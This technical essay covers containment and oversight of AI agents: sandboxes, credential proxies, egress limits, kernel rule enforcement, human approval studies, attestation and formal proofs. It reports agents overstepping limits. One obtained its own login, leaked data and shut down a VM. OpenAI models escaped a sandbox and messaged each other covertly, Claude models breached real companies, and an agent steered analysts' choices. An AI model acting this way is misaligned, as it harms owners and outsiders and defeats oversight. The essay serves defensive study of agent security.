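Microsoft's Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent investigates faults in cloud services and can help repair them. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026), by two of the agent's engineers, describes four incidents, none involving an attacker, that made them redesign it.

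| What the agent did | Which boundary was missing |
|---|---|
| Obtained a new GitHub login for itself when its token expired | The code that managed logins was within the agent's reach |
| Sent a test screenshot to a public text-recognition service | Nothing limited outgoing traffic |
| Saved a customer's credential in its memory, with a note never to use it | Nothing removed secrets from the material it read |
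| Shut down a virtual machine after a failure interrupted its five safety checks | Nothing outside the agent required the checks to finish |

The engineers moved the agent's tools and the code it writes into a microVM, a small virtual machine built to start quickly. They preferred this to a container because it gives each agent its own kernel. The harness, which manages policy and credentials, runs elsewhere. But tools such as git still have to log in to other services, and any credential inside the microVM would be available to all the code there. Microsoft's solution works as follows:

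1. The tool asks for a credential in its usual way and receives a handle, a code with no value of its own.
2. The tool sends its request with the handle to a proxy outside the microVM.
3. The proxy checks that the handle belongs to the current tool call, that the destination and operation match, and that nobody has used it before.
4. The proxy adds a real, short-lived credential and forwards the request. The handle then stops working.

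An ordinary login token for an Azure agent lasts about an hour, according to Microsoft's security overview. During that hour, a thief could use it repeatedly for anything it permits. A stolen handle works only through the proxy, and a handle for updating one branch of code does not allow its holder to administer the repository.

The overview is less clear than the engineers' article about where the real credential goes. It describes a separate service that issues a short-lived token to the tool's process, whereas the article says that no real credential enters the microVM. A customer who depends on real credentials staying out of the microVM should ask Microsoft which description is correct.

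Handles do not protect secrets that a legitimate query returns, such as a password in a log file. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes such secrets before the model reads them, but it can only remove those it recognises.

A user with few permissions might get a shared agent to do something that only an administrator may do. To prevent this, Microsoft uses the caller's role to determine which tools, memory and credentials are available. The environment can narrow the caller's authority, but the agent must never widen it. According to Microsoft's *azure sre agent* page, the agent now also has its own identity in the company's login system, which should help administrators separate its permissions from those of its users.

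### Limits on outgoing traffic

An allowlist restricts where data can go, but an approved service may allow more than intended. An outside researcher showed that files could leave Claude Cowork through Anthropic's API, which had to be on the allowlist for the product to work. Anthropic concluded that each entry on an allowlist grants every function available at that address. It added a proxy that accepts API requests only if they carry the virtual machine's own session token. Microsoft's handles address the same problem by naming a specific repository, not just GitHub.

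The list must also cover DNS lookups, which people tend to overlook. Before a program contacts a website by name, it queries a DNS server for the site's numerical address, and the query can carry data out. NVIDIA recommends allowing these lookups only through designated, trusted servers.

Keeping an allowlist current takes work. Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent network integration (preview)* explains that GitHub and the main software registries use large ranges of IP addresses that change often. If a company's firewall can filter only by IP address, an outdated list will stop the agent from working. Administrators can route this traffic around the company's network, but Microsoft advises doing so only as a temporary measure.

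The same documentation lists "Unrestricted" as the default network mode, which lets the agent reach any internet address, but the engineers' article says that outgoing traffic is blocked by default. The two may describe different versions or layers of the product, but a customer who read only the article could leave the network open by mistake. Even in the strictest mode, traffic from the preview's connectors, which link the agent to other services, does not pass through the customer's network.

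### Kernel checks that follow subprocesses

An ordinary sandbox can block access to a file, but it cannot express a rule such as "run the tests before committing code". A check on tool calls can express that rule, but it will miss a commit inside a script that the agent wrote earlier. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) present a system that enforces such rules in the Linux kernel. They found 1,361 rules in the instruction files of 64 software projects, of which 607 concerned commands, files or connections that the kernel could check without examining a file's contents.

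For a Python project, the rule about tests could look like this:

```
kill exec "git" "commit" if AGENT
  unless after exec "pytest" exits 0
  since write "**/*.py"
```

ActPlane ends an attempted commit unless the tests have passed since the last change to a Python file. It labels the agent's process and copies the label to every process the agent starts, so the rule also covers a commit made from inside a script. The `kill` response comes after the kernel has carried out the operation, so for a deletion the owner should use `block`, which refuses the operation beforehand.

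The researchers tested 38 rules on 190 recorded sequences of agent work, 114 of which contained a violation. Some violations happened inside scripts or behind harmless-looking commands.

| System | Violations detected | Compliant sequences wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| ActPlane | 77.2% | 18 of 76 |
| A model that reviews tool calls, pattern matching on tool calls, and FIDES | 34–40% | 24 to 28 of 76 |

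The other systems detected almost none of the most deeply hidden violations. ActPlane's checks are deterministic, but it still missed 23% of violations. A language model had translated the rules, and some of its translations were too narrow. One round of revision raised detection to 94.7%, but the model used the missed cases to revise the rules, so the gain could be smaller on new cases. A false block rate of 24% would also be a serious burden, although the researchers deliberately included compliant sequences that resembled violations.

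When ActPlane's refusal message included the rule that applied and what to do instead, the agent went on to comply in 97.7% of the cases ActPlane detected. With a generic error message, the agent complied in 31.4%.

ActPlane added little overhead. With 32 rules loaded, it increased the time to replay agent work by 1.9% and the time to compile the Linux kernel by 6.5%. With 100 rules, the overhead stayed below 8.4%. None of the measured work triggered a rule.

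On a separate set of 361 tasks that tempted agents to take unsafe actions, ActPlane reduced the number with an unsafe outcome from 106 to 28. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that agents had completed safely without it. Most of its remaining failures involved effects that its kernel checks could not detect, such as a harmful message or a change inside a remote database. Its guarantees depend on the kernel and on the rules the owner loads before the agent starts. The agent can add rules for itself later but cannot weaken the owner's.

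### Containment failures in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but they could use a shared internal service that supplied software packages and had internet access. The models exploited previously unknown flaws in this service to reach the internet.

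OpenAI's technical report identifies two more weaknesses in the arrangement. Many tests used the same credential for the package service, which let agents that were supposed to work separately exchange messages through it. One agent had gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox. The network control outside that machine still blocked its connection, but the agent had another way out through the package service.

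OpenAI had an earlier chance to intervene. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. The company took the service offline on 5 July, tightened access to it and resumed testing two days later. Sandboxes could still reach a service with wider access than they had, and agents had regained internet access by 8 July.

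People disagree about whether this was a configuration error. OpenAI had tested the sandbox and could not have corrected flaws that nobody knew about. Borah (2026), in *OpenAI and Hugging Face Security Incident*, notes that the sandbox had only one permitted network path. But Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that even this path was unnecessary. An owner can often remove such a path by installing packages in advance. The Azure SRE Agent's sandbox comes with more than 700 Python packages, and according to the security overview, the agent cannot install others freely. A task may then fail because it needs a package that nobody anticipated.

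Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and disclosed, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026), the models had reached the internet from, or while working with, a test environment run by Irregular, an outside evaluation company.

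In these cases, Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access and that every system it could reach was part of a simulation, but the network did not block internet access. An unknown flaw in a package service does not explain the incidents. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* attributes them to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The false assurance may have made matters worse, since a model that believed it would have had less reason to treat a real company's server as off limits.

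The incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500, according to figures quoted by Willison (2026). The failure rate per demand is unknown because nobody has reported how many runs tried to contact an outside system.

### Configuration errors and lost capability

Let $q$ be the probability that a hard limit is missing or wrongly set when a demand occurs, and $h$ the probability that a correctly set limit fails because of a flaw in its software. The failure rate per demand is:

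$$p = q + (1-q)\,h$$

Suppose 1% of a company's sandboxes are misconfigured, and a correctly configured one fails once in a million demands. The overall failure rate is then about 1 in 100, almost entirely because of misconfiguration. Replacing a container with a virtual machine would reduce $h$, the failure rate of a correctly configured sandbox, but would barely change the overall rate. To meet its limit of 1 in 1,000, the company with the coding agent would have to reduce configuration errors at least tenfold, for example by testing the live settings.

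Configuration errors also cause failures in clusters. A classifier that misses 1% of forbidden actions has failures spread across the year, but a network left open by mistake stays open to every agent until someone notices. Even at the same average failure rate, the open network can cause many failures at once.

Tighter limits can also make a product less reliable and harder to monitor. When Anthropic ran all of Claude Cowork inside a virtual machine, the product was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent's main loop outside and kept code execution inside, which it says had little effect on security. The virtual machine also prevented companies' security software from monitoring what happened inside it. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this does not replace live monitoring.

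OpenAI now designs its networks so that one compromised workload or service is not enough to reach the internet. It reports that its wider response, which also includes more monitoring and alignment work, has caused significant costs and delays to its research.

Basic file and network limits are usually worthwhile for a coding agent that works on a copy of a project, because they add little delay and can save people more attention than they require. The decision is harder for an agent that repairs live systems, because any restriction may block an action it needs in an emergency. A sandbox also cannot prevent a permitted restart that is a bad idea. For now, Microsoft blocks its agent from deleting anything and requires a person to approve every other change.

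## Human approval of actions

When a person must approve every change, as Microsoft requires for its Azure agent, that person is part of the enforcement mechanism. The harness holds the proposed action, displays it, and runs it only if the reviewer approves. Like a classifier, the reviewer has a miss rate and a false block rate, but costs much more per decision.

### A test with 1,053 reviewers

In August 2026 Anthropic published a direct measurement of the human miss rate. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command could not run even if the tester approved it. Auto mode's classifier judged the same commands.

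The testers blocked 143 commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers missed more than eight in ten commands, far too many for even the lowest safety integrity level. Adding them to the classifier would have helped very little, because they caught only 5.2% of the commands it missed, compared with 14.6% of those it caught. If either could block a command, together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%.

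Approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading prompts after answering many of them, explains part of this. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. But even early in a session, testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands, so shorter sessions would not have made them reliable.

The 13.6% rate may not hold for all reviewers. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result when it announced that auto mode would become the default. The testers did not own the code at risk and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it. Anthropic gave no false block rates for this experiment, and a control that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

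The planted commands may also have been easier for the classifier to flag than overeager steps towards the user's goal, because a command inserted from outside probably has little to do with the user's request. The classifier did miss a larger share of the real overeager actions in Anthropic's earlier test (17%). Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action.

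### Approval in everyday use

Few users seem to review actions carefully before approving them. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This figure alone does not prove inattention, because if only one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. The settings people choose are better evidence. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or told the program to stop asking about shell commands.

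Users seem to rely less on manual approval as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and after roughly 750 sessions the share exceeds 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic's interpretation is that users switch from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That strategy works for a bad edit, which the user can undo, but not for an email the agent has already sent.

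Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the true share who read requests carefully is probably lower.

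Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each one, and 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This result agrees with the tester study but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because the comparison excludes unflagged sessions.

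### What reviewers can judge

People judge approval requests much better when they can understand them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond its assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. Each prompt described the action in plain language. Participants who reviewed every action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions, over four times the rate in Anthropic's study.

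The two rates are not directly comparable, because overreach was common in Yan's test and rare in Anthropic's, and some participants may have been happy to have a lounge pass. But the wording of prompts probably matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files.

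Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan describes the work in ordinary language, and the user usually has an opinion about it. This suggests asking people what the agent should do and leaving most of the checking of individual commands to software.

Many rejections may have been about design or style, so the contrast does not prove that people would notice a dangerous step in a plan. An agent can also argue for its plan. In another Anthropic experiment, 50 analysts each worked with an agent secretly set to favour one of two reasonable options in each of four decisions. UA.News' *Analysts chose AI’s position in 86% of cases* reports that the analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that those who already had a preference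 changed it in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed, but in only 6% when it agreed. The experiment covered a single task with deliberately biased agents, but it is a reason to have the user state the goal and the limits before reading the agent's proposal.

Approving a plan also does not ensure that the agent follows it. The harness still has to check each action against the plan, using either rules in code or a classifier.

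### The case for human participation

Wang and colleagues argue that agents need people because only people can supply intent. A request such as "fix this bug" does not specify which files the agent may change, so a model that checks actions against the request has an imprecise standard. Some of the missing information, such as how much risk the user will tolerate, exists only in the user's mind, so even a more capable model would lack it. An attacker may also be able to manipulate the checking model. A person expresses intent directly by writing a rule or approving an action.

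Their last argument is from industry practice. As of April 2026, 15 of the 21 production systems they examined asked for approval at runtime. None used intent anchoring, their term for having a model check each action against the user's request.

That count of zero is now out of date because auto mode, which performs a check of this kind, became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans on 14 August 2026. The count was arguably too low even in April, since Anthropic had announced auto mode as an option in March. The popularity of runtime approval shows that companies found it practical to build, but doesn't measure how many dangerous actions it stops.

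The argument about missing information holds up better. It fits auto mode's most common mistake, misjudging what the user agreed to. In one version of Yan's test, a model decided which actions needed approval, and it referred all seven overreach actions to the participants. The model could identify actions that went beyond the task, but it couldn't determine whether each participant would want them.

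However, the tester study is strong evidence that a click does not directly express intent, since the 910 testers who approved a dangerous command did not want it to run. Wang and colleagues accept that current approval systems work badly, and compare users to machines for pressing "OK". They want systems to resolve ambiguities while the user is still describing the task, and cite research in which clarifying questions raised agents' success by up to 74%.

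### The price of attention

If an agent asks for approval 100 times a day and each answer takes 10 seconds, the daily cost is:

$$100 \times 10 = 1{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 17 \text{ minutes}$$

Ten seconds is realistic for a short prompt. Yan's participants spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or about 8 seconds each. A long shell command would take longer to understand, and the ten-second estimate excludes the time needed to return to interrupted work.

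Over 220 working days, the 17 minutes add up to about 61 hours, or $3,700 at $60 an hour. Suppose the company with the coding agent pays this, and the prompts include all 20 of the year's deletion attempts. At the testers' rate, the reviewer would stop 2.7 deletions and save $27,200, about seven times the cost of the review. But about 17 deletions would still get through and cost the company about $173,000, when it will accept only $200.

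The agent also waits until someone answers. Inc. Russia reports that in a study of Anthropic's own staff, agents spent about 80% of session time waiting for a human reply. That includes waiting for new instructions as well as approvals, so permission prompts account for at most that share of the time.

### When and how to ask

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a fixed budget and compares a guard that triggers five approval requests a day with one that triggers 500. After 300 harmless requests, the reviewer is likely to approve a malicious one without reading it. These results come from modelling, not from tests on people, but they fit the decline that Anthropic measured.

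Asking less often does not guarantee better answers, though. With the model screening actions, Yan's participants received 10 prompts instead of 18, yet they approved 46% of the overreach, compared with 40% for those asked about every action. A session of 18 prompts may be too short for fatigue to matter. People may also assume that a screened action is probably fine.

The owner can reduce the number of prompts by settling the easy cases in advance. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that first applies rules for actions to deny, then rules for actions to allow, and refers only the remainder to a person. It sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and by how much damage they could do. For the coding agent, the result might be:

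| Action | Can someone undo it? | Possible damage | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file in the working copy | Yes | Small | Allow; review the changes later |
| Email a customer | No | Moderate | One person approves |
| Change the structure of the live database | With difficulty | Large | One person approves, after a test on a copy |
| Erase old customer records for good | No | Very large | Two people approve |
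| Delete the backups | No | Catastrophic | Deny |

Automatic denial is better than a prompt when the answer should always be no, but people are reluctant to rule actions out in advance. Another group in Yan's study could set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Every attempt to read private data in the simulation was overreach, so "never" would have blocked no legitimate action, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. When the prompts came, this group approved two-thirds of the overreach. They still reported feeling highly in control, so user satisfaction is poor evidence that an approval system works.

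People are most willing to read prompts about irreversible actions. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists a few actions that Claude Code will not approve automatically in any mode, including recognised commands to delete critical folders. Users who have switched off all other prompts still get the deletion prompt unless they disable it separately.

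A good approval prompt states the action's consequences. A reviewer can judge "Delete 1,206 customer records from the live database; no backup exists" but may not be able to judge the underlying command. The harness should produce this description from the action itself, because an agent that has misunderstood the task will also describe the action wrongly. Systems such as Caper and Tether, which record a command's effects, could supply the details.

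Salerno and colleagues recommend that the approval prompt separate what the agent is technically allowed to do from what the user asked for. They would let the user reject either a single action or the whole approach. Without that choice, an agent denied permission to delete a table with one command might try another. They also warn against turning repeated approvals into a standing permission, since the user may have approved out of fatigue.

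For the gravest actions, the owner can require a second approver. If the first reviewer misses a share $m_1$ of dangerous actions, and the second misses a share $m_2$ of those that the first approved, the combined miss rate is:

$$m = m_1 \times m_2$$

Two careful reviewers who each miss 10% of deletions would together miss 1% if their mistakes are independent. Two reviewers as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would still miss about 75%. To help keep their mistakes independent, the second reviewer should decide without knowing the first's answer, and preferably have different knowledge, such as responsibility for the database instead of the code. Even the careful pair would miss ten times the company's limit of 1 in 1,000 deletions, so the company should keep the read-only account and use approval for the legitimate changes that the account blocks.

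Like Anthropic, the company can measure how often its reviewers miss dangerous requests by occasionally showing them one that cannot run. If the reviewers refused all of 30 such requests, that would support a claim that they miss no more than 1 in 10.

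## Hardware controls and proven software

Human reviewers get tired, and a sandbox is only as reliable as the kernel or hypervisor that enforces it. An owner who needs a stronger guarantee can use limits built into hardware, or enforcement software that comes with a mathematical proof. Some of these mechanisms are very expensive, and all of them secure narrow properties, such as "only approved software receives the database key".

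### Trusted execution and attestation

A company that runs its agent on a cloud provider's computer normally has to trust the provider. Anyone who controls the host's operating system or hypervisor can read the agent's data and could switch off its policy engine. A trusted execution environment is a part of the computer that the processor protects from whoever controls the host. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a current version. Intel's TDX encrypts a virtual machine's memory, and a special mode of NVIDIA's chips extends the protection to the GPUs, which do most of the model's calculations, and to the connections between them.

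Encryption does not establish which software is running inside the environment, so the owner also needs attestation. Suppose the company with the coding agent wants to give its database key only to a harness that contains the rule against deletions:

1. As the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a hash of the software it loads. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. If components load one after another, the measurement $M$ after component $c_i$ also depends on all the earlier ones: $M_i = h(M_{i-1} \,\|\, c_i)$, where $h$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two pieces of data.
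2. The company's key server, which acts as the verifier, sends a new random number so that nobody can reuse an old report.
3. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, the security settings and the random number. Intel has certified the signing key. The GPU signs a separate report with a key that NVIDIA has certified.
4. The key server checks the signatures and certificates, and compares the measurement with a list of approved versions.
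5. If everything matches, the key server sends the database key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the environment.

A successful check establishes that genuine hardware loaded particular software with particular settings, but the software may still have bugs, and someone may have taken control of it since. The company must make sure the measurement includes the harness and its rules, not just the operating system. Every update to the harness changes the measurement, so someone has to approve the new value before the agent can work again. Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on such environments, so the guarantee is weaker against people with physical access to the machine.

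### The cost of confidential computing

Running software in such an environment is called confidential computing. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, 2025) measured a 4–8% throughput loss on NVIDIA's older H100 GPUs. Asad and Grunseid tested the newer B200.

| Work | Slowdown with protection on |
|---|---|
| H100: generating text | 4–8% |
| B200: generating text on one GPU, with adapted software | Under 1% |
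| B200: generating text on four or eight GPUs, with adapted software | About 1.5% or 3% |
| B200: generating text on one GPU, with unmodified software | 35–39% |
| B200: training on eight GPUs | 10–13%, or 24% with a more compact number format |

Most of the delay comes from communication. Sending one instruction to a B200 took about 3.5 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. In a test that sent 181 instructions separately for each step of text generation, each step took 2.4 times as long with protection. When the software recorded the instructions in advance and submitted them together, protection made each step only 4% longer. An owner who measures a 35% loss should check how the software submits instructions before buying more GPUs.

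Encrypting traffic between GPUs also adds a delay that better software can't remove. The delay matters most for short answers, because the GPUs exchange a lot of data while they process the prompt. On eight GPUs, the performance loss was about 14% for answers of 256 tokens and 1% for answers of 2,048.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which may benefit from a low figure, and they tested a single machine. But *EnclaveX* (2026) found a similar pattern on the H200, where the penalty shrank as inputs and batches grew, as Chrapek had found on the H100. Asad and Grunseid assumed the security guarantee holds and did not measure attestation or start-up time. The protected mode also disables some tools for diagnosing slow programs and blocks direct transfers between GPUs in different machines, so a model that needs several machines may cost more to run.

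### Limits that need no trust in software

A one-way network link, or data diode, can consist of an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. Data cannot travel backwards because the receiving end has no transmitter. A company could use such a link to copy an agent's logs to a separate network, and the agent couldn't use the link to alter the copies. Because the sender gets no confirmation that the data arrived, the company needs software that repeats messages or detects gaps. The diode doesn't inspect the data it carries, which could include private information or planted instructions.

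Software has more trouble than hardware guaranteeing that data flows in only one direction. An abstract from the seL4 Summit (2026), a conference about the seL4 operating system kernel, describes work to prevent a supposedly one-way message channel from leaking information back to the sender through timing.

A physical interlock prevents a machine from operating in a dangerous state. In IEC's example of a rotating blade, a switch under the cover could cut the motor's power directly when the cover is opened. If an AI agent controlled the motor, none of its commands could turn the blade while the cover was open, provided the switch did not depend on the agent's controller. Switches wear out and workers sometimes bypass them, so the owner has to inspect and test them. An interlock also stops the machine regardless of why someone opened the cover.

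A cap on outgoing bandwidth can make the theft of a large file very slow. Sending $S$ bytes over a link that carries $r$ bits a second takes:

$$t = \frac{8S}{r}$$

For one terabyte of model weights and a cap of one megabit a second, this gives:

$$t = \frac{8 \times 10^{12}}{10^6} = 8 \times 10^6 \text{ seconds} \approx 93 \text{ days}$$

If legitimate traffic fills 90% of the link, the theft takes about two and a half years. If the thief can compress the weights to a quarter of their size, it takes 23 days instead of 93. Either way, the owner has time to notice, but only if someone is monitoring for unusual traffic.

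The cap need not stop people from using the model, because text uses little bandwidth. At 100 tokens a second and about 4 bytes per token, one answer uses 3,200 bits a second. A one-megabit-per-second link could carry about 300 answers at once, ignoring network protocol overhead. Images and video would need much more bandwidth.

However, a cap offers almost no protection for small secrets. A 10-megabyte customer list could leave in 80 seconds, and a password in less than a millisecond. The cap must also apply to the combined traffic on all links, and it doesn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building. If the cap is a setting on a network switch, the owner has to trust the switch's software and its administrators. Equipment that physically cannot run faster avoids this.

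### Controls built into AI chips

Governments want hardware controls for another purpose, to keep advanced AI chips out of countries to which sellers may not export them. These controls enforce limits on a chip's location or use, and have little to do with whether an agent follows its owner's rules.

The main product on the market in 2026 is NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes an open-source program that customers install on their servers. It collects data about the GPUs without changing anything and sends it to NVIDIA's cloud service. On the two newest generations of chips, it can also use attestation to confirm a chip's identity and configuration. It became generally available in May 2026, and according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, it covers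 more than 100,000 GPUs.

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the US would have to use its monitoring software. The company gave no start date and did not explain exactly how it would verify locations during audits. Jacobs points out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software can't switch off a GPU. It can therefore help detect smuggling but can't stop a smuggled chip from working, and smugglers have good reason not to install it.

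Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that NVIDIA developed a way to estimate location partly from network delays. The principle is simple. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a trusted server sends a message and gets a reply after $t$ milliseconds, the chip's distance $d$ in kilometres satisfies:

$$d \le \frac{200\,t}{2}$$

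A reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres. A slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip is farther away, because a congested network could also have caused the delay. The chip has to sign the reply with its own key, or another computer nearby could reply in its place.

Mandatory location checks for all exported chips are less mature. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking that Congress was considering "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster said NVIDIA's staff had told him privately, though not in writing, that the company could do it.

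Usage limits so far exist only as research designs and early prototypes. In one kind of design, a chip would count its operations and stop after a set number unless it received a new signed licence. This would actually enforce the limit, but anyone who stole the licensing key could evade it, and a fault in the licensing system could shut down legitimate customers' chips. Fleet Intelligence has no such function.

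The legislation requires less than some of these designs would allow. The Chip Security Act would direct the US Commerce Department to require a security mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. That version did not make location tracking or remote shutdown compulsory, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). It accepted on-site audits as one of the possible mechanisms and would have given the department a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the text calls for "periodic" rather than random audits, so a company might have time to move chips before inspectors arrived.

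Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed by early December to attach the bill to the annual defence package. Congress had not yet passed the package, so the requirement was still a proposal.

### Machine-checked proof: seL4

Testing cannot establish very low failure rates, as Butler and Finelli showed, but a proof can cover every possible input. Engineers write a specification, a mathematical description of what the program may do. They write a proof that the program meets the specification, and a small program called a proof checker verifies each step. This satisfies Anderson's third requirement for a reference monitor, that someone can verify the monitor.

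The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is an operating system kernel reduced to a few essential functions, such as keeping programs apart and passing messages between them. Trustworthy Systems' *L4.Verified* dates the original proof to 2009. The proof established that the kernel's code $C$ can do only what its abstract specification $A$ permits:

$$\mathrm{runs}(C) \subseteq \mathrm{runs}(A)$$

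If no run of the specification breaks a safety property, no run of the code does either. Secrecy doesn't carry over as easily, because it depends on comparing runs. The seL4 team therefore needed further proofs for its security properties. These show that an application cannot change data, obstruct another application's access to resources or learn information without authorisation. According to the seL4 Summit's abstracts, the team recently extended these proofs to 64-bit Arm processors. Proofs about timing leaks are still in progress.

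The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and about 600 lines of assembly code worked correctly. The team later extended the proof to the compiled program, which removed the need to trust the compiler. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) notes that much of what an ordinary operating system does, including complex parts of memory management, happens outside the microkernel. An agent running on seL4 could therefore still damage files through a faulty file system. More generally, a keynote abstract from the summit notes that a whole system may remain unpredictable even if every component behaves as proven.

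The proof took about 20 person-years according to *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), or 22 according to the operating systems survey. At $60 an hour, 20 person-years would cost about $2.1 million, for a kernel with only 8,700 lines of C. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that checking the kernel again after the team added one feature took around another person-year. It also cites evidence that a proof's length grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves, so doubling the statement's length would roughly quadruple the proof's.

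At these prices, the company with the coding agent could not justify proving its own kernel. It could use seL4, which has already been proven, but would have to adapt its software to an unfamiliar system.

### Machine-checked proof: Cedar

The developers of Cedar, the policy engine that can enforce the $50 refund limit, chose an approach that takes less work. They wrote a short model of the engine in Lean, a language for programs and proofs, and proved properties of the model. One is that the engine allows a request only if some permit rule applies and no forbid rule does. Another is that a rule accepted by Cedar's validator cannot cause certain errors, such as comparing a number with a name, as long as the application's data match the schema.

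The engine that customers run is a separate program written in Rust, and the proofs do not apply to it directly. The developers generate large numbers of random rules and requests, run them through both versions, and investigate any difference. They reported four bugs found in the validator while writing proofs and another 21 found across Cedar through random testing. This approach takes much less proof work than seL4 did, because the model is short and the developers don't have to prove anything about the faster production code. However, the guarantee for the production engine depends partly on testing.

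Neither version can correct a bad rule or stop a refund that the harness never submits to it. In the earlier formula for configuration errors, a proof reduces $h$, the failure rate of a correctly configured control, but not $q$, the probability of a wrong configuration.

### How AI has changed the cost of proof

AI systems have greatly reduced the work of writing proofs. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), Kaashoek and Zeldovich used Claude Code to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system whose kernel is about three-quarters the size of seL4.

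| | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of kernel | 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Size of proof | About 200,000 lines | About 1.6 million lines |
| Time | 20–22 person-years | 102 days, with AI agents |
| Updating the proof | About a person-year for one major feature | Several hours after a change to the code |

Even if both researchers had worked on xv6 every day, the work would have taken less than seven person-months. They spent under $3,000 on Claude subscriptions, plus the cost of cloud computers. Nobody had to read the agents' proofs, because the proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it.

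The comparison somewhat exaggerates the savings. The seL4 team had to develop many of its methods, and the two figures for updating probably reflect changes of very different sizes. Kaashoek and Zeldovich are experts who designed the overall proof plan, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. Their proof covers safety properties but not secrecy between programs. For example, it shows that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only that text or a listed error, but a system that printed nothing would also satisfy this.

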